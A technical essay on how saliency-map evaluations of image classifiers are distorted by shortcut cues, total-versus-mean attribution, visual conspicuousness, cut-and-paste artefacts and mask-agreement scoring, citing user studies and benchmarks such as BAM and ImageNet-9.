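Participants could also choose a reason for their rating. For the models they firmly rejected, they mostly cited wrong labels. For the shortcut model, most participants shown each type of map said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. The paper's summary, that people relied primarily on the predictions, therefore fits the other faults better than this one, where there were few signs of the problem in the labels and people turned to the maps.

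This seems to have worked to some extent with Gradient and SmoothGrad, because the mean rating fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points. The shortcut model did slightly better than the normal one with Integrated Gradients. The labels came from the same model regardless of which maps were shown with them, so the gap of about a point between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad probably comes from the maps.

We can't tell whether the Integrated Gradients maps lacked the information or the readers missed it. The SSIM scores come from a different network, and the paper reports no test of the ResNet50 on backgrounds alone. To find out, an experimenter would have to check the maps against background swaps and show readers those same maps. If readers approved the model even when the maps were accurate, that would mean the readers had missed the information.

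The study also had no group that saw only the labels. Adebayo and colleagues added one in 2022, in a study of 200 people with the same rating scale. Some participants learned in advance which cues the model might be using, and the others didn't. The median ratings for the shortcut model were:

| Shown with the labels | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
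| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Every kind of explanation lowered the rating by at least a point, but only participants who were warned and shown TCAV scores favored rejection. A warning did not change the median rating for SmoothGrad. The cues were a tag, a stripe and a blurred background, so the result may not hold for scene backgrounds, such as a canyon behind a dog.

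A recommendation also measures a reader's understanding only indirectly. Someone may see that the model uses the canyon and still recommend the model because all its labels are right. More recent studies use other measures. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a reader can be satisfied with a misleading map.

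*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a more suitable task. Participants study a few images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict its output on new images. One of the tasks is to tell huskies from wolves, a well-known case because an earlier classifier had used snow to recognise wolves. With composite images, a study could ask what the model will predict when a beagle is moved from the canyon to the snow, and a reader who has understood the shortcut should answer "Great Pyrenees".

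### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these composite tests, the experimenter knows the cue, and the plain mask depends on knowing where it is. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that methods which can confirm a suspected cue may fail to reveal an unsuspected one. An engineer who doesn't know that a hospital tag matters may inspect only X-rays without the tag, where the map can't highlight it. The sky and bamboo result therefore supports, at most, using maps to confirm a suspected cue.

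*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a similar example for Grad-CAM. A classifier had learned to rely on a patch added to its training images, and it misclassified a test image without the patch. Grad-CAM couldn't show the cause, because the patch was absent. The paper's method looks for the responsible pixels in the training images.

Backgrounds are harder to overlook than tags, since every photograph has one. A reader who opens any image from the sky and bamboo set can see the shortcut, but may not realize which property of the background matters. When the cue was a blurred background, the 2022 paper's scores for matching the known region were only 0.13 to 0.35. However, another table in the paper, apparently of the same measure, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, so it is unclear how badly the methods did.

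Researchers can look for unsuspected cues by combining maps from many images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by saliency, and compares the average rankings of three models with a statistical test. The method needs no mask or list of concepts. A tag that always sits in the same corner should stand out in the average ranking. But a sky behind birds in different positions would be spread over many blocks, and separating it from the birds might require the masks that the method was designed to avoid.

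## What distorts the comparison of object and background

Someone looking at a saliency map of a duck on a lake usually wants to know whether the duck or the lake affected the model's output more. The two differ greatly in size, so the answer can depend on how the reader combines the pixel values in each region.

Suppose the duck covers 15 per cent of the pixels and gets 40 per cent of the attribution. The background has more attribution in total (60 per cent), but the duck has more per pixel, because its pixels average 40/15, or about 2.7 times the image mean, while the background's average 60/85, or about 0.7 times. The two measures give opposite rankings whenever the duck's share of the attribution is between 15 and 50 per cent.

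### Total or mean attribution

Published papers use both rules. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026), which changes how vision transformers distribute attention, compares totals by dividing the attention on the object by all the attention in the image, which would give the duck 0.40. *ForAug* (2025), which trains classifiers on composite images, divides the object's share of the attribution by its share of the area, which would give 2.7. *Where is the Model Looking At?* (2020) divides the object's mean by the background's mean, which would give 3.8.

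*On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning* (2022) gives the usual reason for correcting for object size, which is that larger objects would otherwise get more credit under a uniform saliency map.

A region's total saliency is closer than its average per pixel to what a change of background measures. Suppose the saliencies add up to the score, as they do for Integrated Gradients, and the duck contributes 4 points and the lake 6. If the contributions don't interact, removing the lake lowers the score more than removing the duck, even though each lake pixel contributes less. A measure of context reliance should therefore rank the lake higher.

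Noise can distort a comparison of total saliency when the background is much larger than the object. If a map has 100 pixels, and the duck's 15 pixels each have a saliency of 0.5 while the other 85 have a meaningless 0.1, the duck's total is 7.5 and the background's is 8.5. Comparing means avoids this error but can hide evidence concentrated in a few pixels. For example, five pixels of ripples might have a saliency of 1.0, the rest of the lake 0, and each of the duck's pixels 0.2. The background then has the higher total (5 to 3), but its mean is only 0.06, compared with the duck's 0.2.

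*Inhibited Self-Attention* repeats its calculation at 100 thresholds, each time ignoring attention below the threshold. In the first example, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 leaves only the duck. In the second, any threshold between 0.2 and 1.0 leaves only the ripples. Totals at several thresholds can therefore be used to tell apart two cases that look the same when only one number is reported.

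Correcting for the object's area does not show whether a low score comes from the model or from the saliency map. *ForAug* reported that the Swin transformer scored below 1 with Grad-CAM, meaning that the object received less saliency than its share of the image area. The paper suggests that the implementation may be the cause, but this is hard to confirm or rule out without measuring how much the model relies on context.

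BAM avoids the choice between total and mean because, for any one image, Yang and Kim compare the same region across two models or two inputs. The region has the same number of pixels in both cases, so totals and means put the two values in the same order. However, BAM's measures do not test the ranking within a single map.

### Attribution that follows visibility

A map may also favour whatever has high "feature salience", meaning that it is conspicuous in the image, whether or not the model uses it. The edge detector in earlier examples was an imaginary worst case, but *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compared five saliency methods with a real edge filter.

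They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a translucent watermark in three ways:

- In the confounded set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced set, half of each class had it.
- In the third set, no image had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each set. The networks trained on the confounded set learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both.

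Clark and colleagues then drew maps for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the mean saliency of the watermark's pixels by the mean of the whole image, which is the calculation in *ForAug* applied to a watermark. These are the results for dogs with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
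| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| The image itself (no model) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

When the same dogs had no watermark, the saliency methods scored between 0.97 and 1.24. The watermark therefore attracts attribution whether or not it helped the network in training, and an edge filter that doesn't use the network gives a similar figure.

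The choice of rule also matters here. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so a value of 1.80 means it receives 22 per cent of the total attribution. If the two regions were compared by total, the rest of the image would lead by more than three to one.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on how conspicuous a feature is, not on what the model learned. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in their measure, while whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

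The second figure probably understates how well the methods tell the two kinds of network apart. The calculation appears to pool images with and without the watermark, and the watermark causes most of the spread. For watermarked dogs alone, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the training explains about 10 to 30 per cent of the spread. All five methods also correctly give the watermark more attribution in the confounded networks, so a comparison of two models on the same images, like BAM's, would have succeeded on average.

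Integrated Gradients gives the watermark 1.80 times the average attribution if the network learned to use it and 1.64 times if it was useless. The watermark looks bright in both maps, so a reader with only one map and no second model for comparison can't tell from the brightness whether the network used it.

Networks that had never seen a watermark produced the highest values, but not all of these are false highlights. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the confounded test set, so the unfamiliar watermark did change their scores, apparently towards "cat". Clark and colleagues had a clean and a confounded version of each test image, so the change in score between the two could be used to check how much of the attribution is justified.

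A preference for visible features can also mean two things, that a method follows large input values or that it follows edges. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but the bright watermark now had low values. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε switched from highlighting the watermark to avoiding it, and Integrated Gradients mostly did the same. These methods had followed the size of the input values. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as did the edge filter, which suggests that they follow edges.

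In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images. They took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles from COCO and split each into hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The network came to depend heavily on brightness, and its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images.

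For that network, darkening an image is as informative as brightening it, so a good method should give the lightness channel more attribution in both cases. Only Deconvolution did so. The other four methods gave lightness more attribution in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. This is only indirect evidence about objects and backgrounds, because the test compared colour channels rather than image regions. Still, such a method would probably produce different maps for a white dog at night and a black dog on snow, even if the model relied on both dogs equally.

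This result may not fully carry over to a pasted dog. Both the watermark and the dog are conspicuous things an experimenter added to a picture, but the watermark consists of thin strokes, so nearly all its pixels are close to an edge. In a square object 96 pixels wide, the outermost ring contains only 380 of 9,216 pixels, or 4 per cent. The object also has edges inside it, but a method that follows edges should still raise the mean of a solid object less than that of a line of text. The study also used networks much smaller than a ResNet50 and didn't include Gradient or Grad-CAM.

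The direction of the error depends on the picture. Visibility favours a dog against a plain sky, because the dog is the most conspicuous thing in the image, but it may favour the background when a plain white duck is in front of bamboo, whose stems can have more edges than the duck. In BAM, the bias reduces the model contrast score, and it lowers the input dependence rate whenever the dog is more conspicuous than the scenery it hides. It can't dominate the input dependence rate, though, because every method that Li and colleagues tested on eBAM did better than chance.

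An easy control is to score an edge filter and the raw image on the same composites as the saliency methods. If an edge filter puts 50 per cent of its output on the dog, a saliency method that puts 55 per cent there does little better. Clark and colleagues also ask for test images whose informative parts blend into their surroundings. They warn that tests with conspicuous inserted features, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, can make saliency methods look better than they are.

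### Errors from cutting and pasting

A pasted dog also has a hard outline. In BAM this outline shows where the object is, though not its class, because every object has one. The object classifier could learn to look for cut edges, which would be useless in ordinary photographs. Its maps would then focus more tightly on the object in BAM than in real use, and the test would overstate how well the saliency methods work. For accuracy on ImageNet-9, the same-class swap largely controls for rough edges. Yang and Kim have no such control for maps. Comparing maps for the same composites with hard and softened outlines would provide one.

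Imperfect cut-outs have the opposite effect, making a classifier seem less reliant on context than it is. Suppose GrabCut leaves a fringe of blue sky around a bird, which is then pasted into a bedroom. The fringe is a piece of the bird's usual background, so the classifier loses less accuracy than it would with a clean cut, and the measured background gap is too small. Xiao and colleagues also recommend the same-class swap as a control for these traces, but it only partly works, because the fringe helps the classifier most when the new background is wrong and adds little when that background already suits the class. Saliency on the fringe also counts as saliency on the object, because the fringe lies inside the mask.

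The reverse mistake leaves some of the object in the background. ImageNet's rectangles sometimes mark only one of two dogs, and a classifier that recognized the second dog in the "background" would appear to rely on scenery. Xiao and colleagues removed such images from the test set by hand. For BAM, Yang and Kim filtered out scenes that already contained one of their ten kinds of object.

Pasted objects often have an implausible scale and position. In a BAM image, a backpack can be as large as a bed and hang near the ceiling. The classifiers were trained on such images, so the odd placement should have little effect on them, and the model contrast score changed little when Yang and Kim altered scale and position. However, that check doesn't compare plausible with implausible placement. A classifier trained on photographs could misclassify a fish in mid-air for reasons that have little to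 do with the colours or textures of the background, and the experimenter would count the error as context reliance.

Natural object sizes cause a different problem, because size is a clue to the class. Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on cut-out objects on black. It classified about 23 per cent of the background-only images correctly, where chance is 11 per cent. The network had never seen a useful background, so it was probably using the size of the rectangle cut out to remove the object. A network trained on random backgrounds reached about 15 per cent. Accuracy on background-only images can therefore overstate how much a classifier uses the scenery.

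The object also hides part of the scene, which affects single maps as well as BAM's removal check. In a map, the hidden scenery can't receive attribution, so a larger object lowers the background's total even if the model would have used what lies behind it. This error favours the object and is largest when the object covers the most informative part of the scene, such as the bed in a bedroom. Yang and Kim's random masks give a baseline for chance, but they don't correct for what each object hides. One could paste the same object at several positions in a scene and average the results.

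Filling the background with one colour creates a picture unlike most training images, and any errors this causes will inflate the estimate of context reliance. Some evidence suggests that plain backgrounds don't always cause such errors. BAM's object classifier did slightly better with grey backgrounds than with scenes. The accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network trained on random backgrounds varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across the five test sets that contained the object, including the set with black backgrounds. However, both networks had learned to classify objects on backgrounds that didn't match them, so an ordinary classifier may react differently.

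The fill colour can also determine the result of a saliency test. Gradient x Input gives black pixels zero attribution, so on a black background it puts all its attribution on the object for every model, and the map's focus on the object is not evidence about the model. A grey background has the same effect if the software subtracts the average colour before the image reaches the network, because the grey pixels become zero.

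### An uninformative background can still matter

Even with perfect cut-outs, the comparison still assumes that a model has no reason to use a background that doesn't predict the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* makes this assumption explicit. Its images show circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, in random colours, sizes, angles and positions on crowded illustrations from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The paper argues that because the background isn't predictive, including it in the attribution is "definitely an error".

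The networks' high accuracy on images they hadn't seen in training is good evidence that the background rarely changes the predicted class. But the background could still change the score for that class, which is what most saliency methods explain.

Consider how a network could find a figure of unknown colour. No particular pixel value marks the figure, so the network has to look for places where neighbouring pixels differ. Let $o$ be the brightness just inside the outline and $b$ the brightness just outside it, and let one unit of the network compute

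$$r = |o-b|.$$

If $o=0.8$ and $b=0.3$, the response is 0.5. If the experimenter changes the background to $b=0.75$, the response falls to 0.05 and the network can hardly detect the figure. By itself, $b$ carries no information about the class, but the network cannot detect the outline without it.

The derivative of $r$ is +1 for the inside pixel and −1 for the outside pixel, so a Gradient map with absolute values correctly gives both the same saliency. If the map keeps only positive values, the brighter side gets all the saliency. For a dark figure on a bright page, that side is the background, and the benchmark would count a correctly calculated map as completely wrong.

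The empty figures raise the same difficulty more directly. If the illustration shows through the middle of an empty circle, those pixels belong to the background, but the network needs them to distinguish an empty circle from a filled one.

BAM's results contradict the assumption. The object classifier does slightly better on grey backgrounds than on scenes, so the scenes evidently caused it to misclassify some images. A saliency map that marked the pixels responsible as evidence against the correct class would be accurate.

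Clark and colleagues discuss a related case, which they call suppressors. A suppressor doesn't predict the label, but a good model uses it to cancel unwanted variation in a feature that does. Suppose a translucent object adds +1 or −1 to the background beneath it, depending on its class. A pixel inside the object then has the value $s+b$, where $s$ is the class signal and $b$ is the background value, and a neighbour outside has the value $b$. Subtracting the neighbour's value from the pixel's leaves $s$, so the best model gives the uninformative neighbour a weight as large in magnitude as the informative pixel's.

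Whether highlighting the neighbour is a mistake depends on what the map is for. Clark and colleagues want maps to identify shortcuts, so they hold that an important feature must be statistically associated with the label. By that standard, highlighting the neighbour is a mistake. It is correct if the map is meant to show what the model used, which is the better standard for BAM, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds because that is what their tests concern.

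The contrast argument can explain bright patches in the background only when they are close to the figure's outline, so experimenters could leave a narrow band around the mask out of the calculation. For pixels farther away, they could paste the same figure in the same place on many illustrations and record how much the score varies. If it hardly varies, attribution far from the figure is very probably an error.

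The benchmark's scoring also distorts the comparison, because it favours maps that fill in the figure evenly. It uses the cosine similarity between map and mask, which is 1 when the two are proportional. A uniform map scores $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the figure's share of the image, so a blank white map scores 0.39 for a figure that covers 15 per cent. A map that marks only the outline, with a fifth of the figure's pixels, scores $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45, even if the network uses only the outline.

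These choices affect the paper's conclusions because it uses agreement with the mask to decide which other measures of map quality to trust. Its own measure, ARCC, came first. ARCC combines how strongly the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels, how stable the map is, and how little of the image it highlights. Small masks favor the last property. On FunnyBirds, where the reference score includes measured changes in output after removing parts of the bird, ARCC did no better than ROAD, which measures only the first property. The difference between the datasets may have other causes, but ARCC has a clear lead only where the mask is the reference.

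### Agreement with the object's mask

A saliency map that matches the object's mask is also not safe evidence that the model relies on the object. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to produce such maps. They searched for the image regions that best preserved the prediction when everything else was hidden, and penalised the network when those regions lay outside the mask.

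For a ResNet-101 on photographs from COCO, the share of maps that hit the object rose from 37.9 to 48.9 per cent with Grad-CAM and from 40.3 to 46.0 per cent with RISE. Neither method was used in training, so the improvement isn't specific to the maps that Chen and colleagues optimised. They still caution that such agreement doesn't prove that the network relies causally on the object. This caution doesn't come from a separate experiment, but visibility alone justifies it.

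Their figures also show that better agreement doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. On ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, two older training methods raised a vision transformer's hit rate from 87 to about 91 per cent, although the rates varied by up to several points between runs. Accuracy fell from 79 per cent to 70 per cent with one method and 71 per cent with the other.

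Chen and colleagues also trained networks on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, but compared these with their own networks by accuracy on ordinary photographs. Testing all of these networks on the same objects with same-class and random-class backgrounds would show whether the networks with better-looking maps rely less on context.
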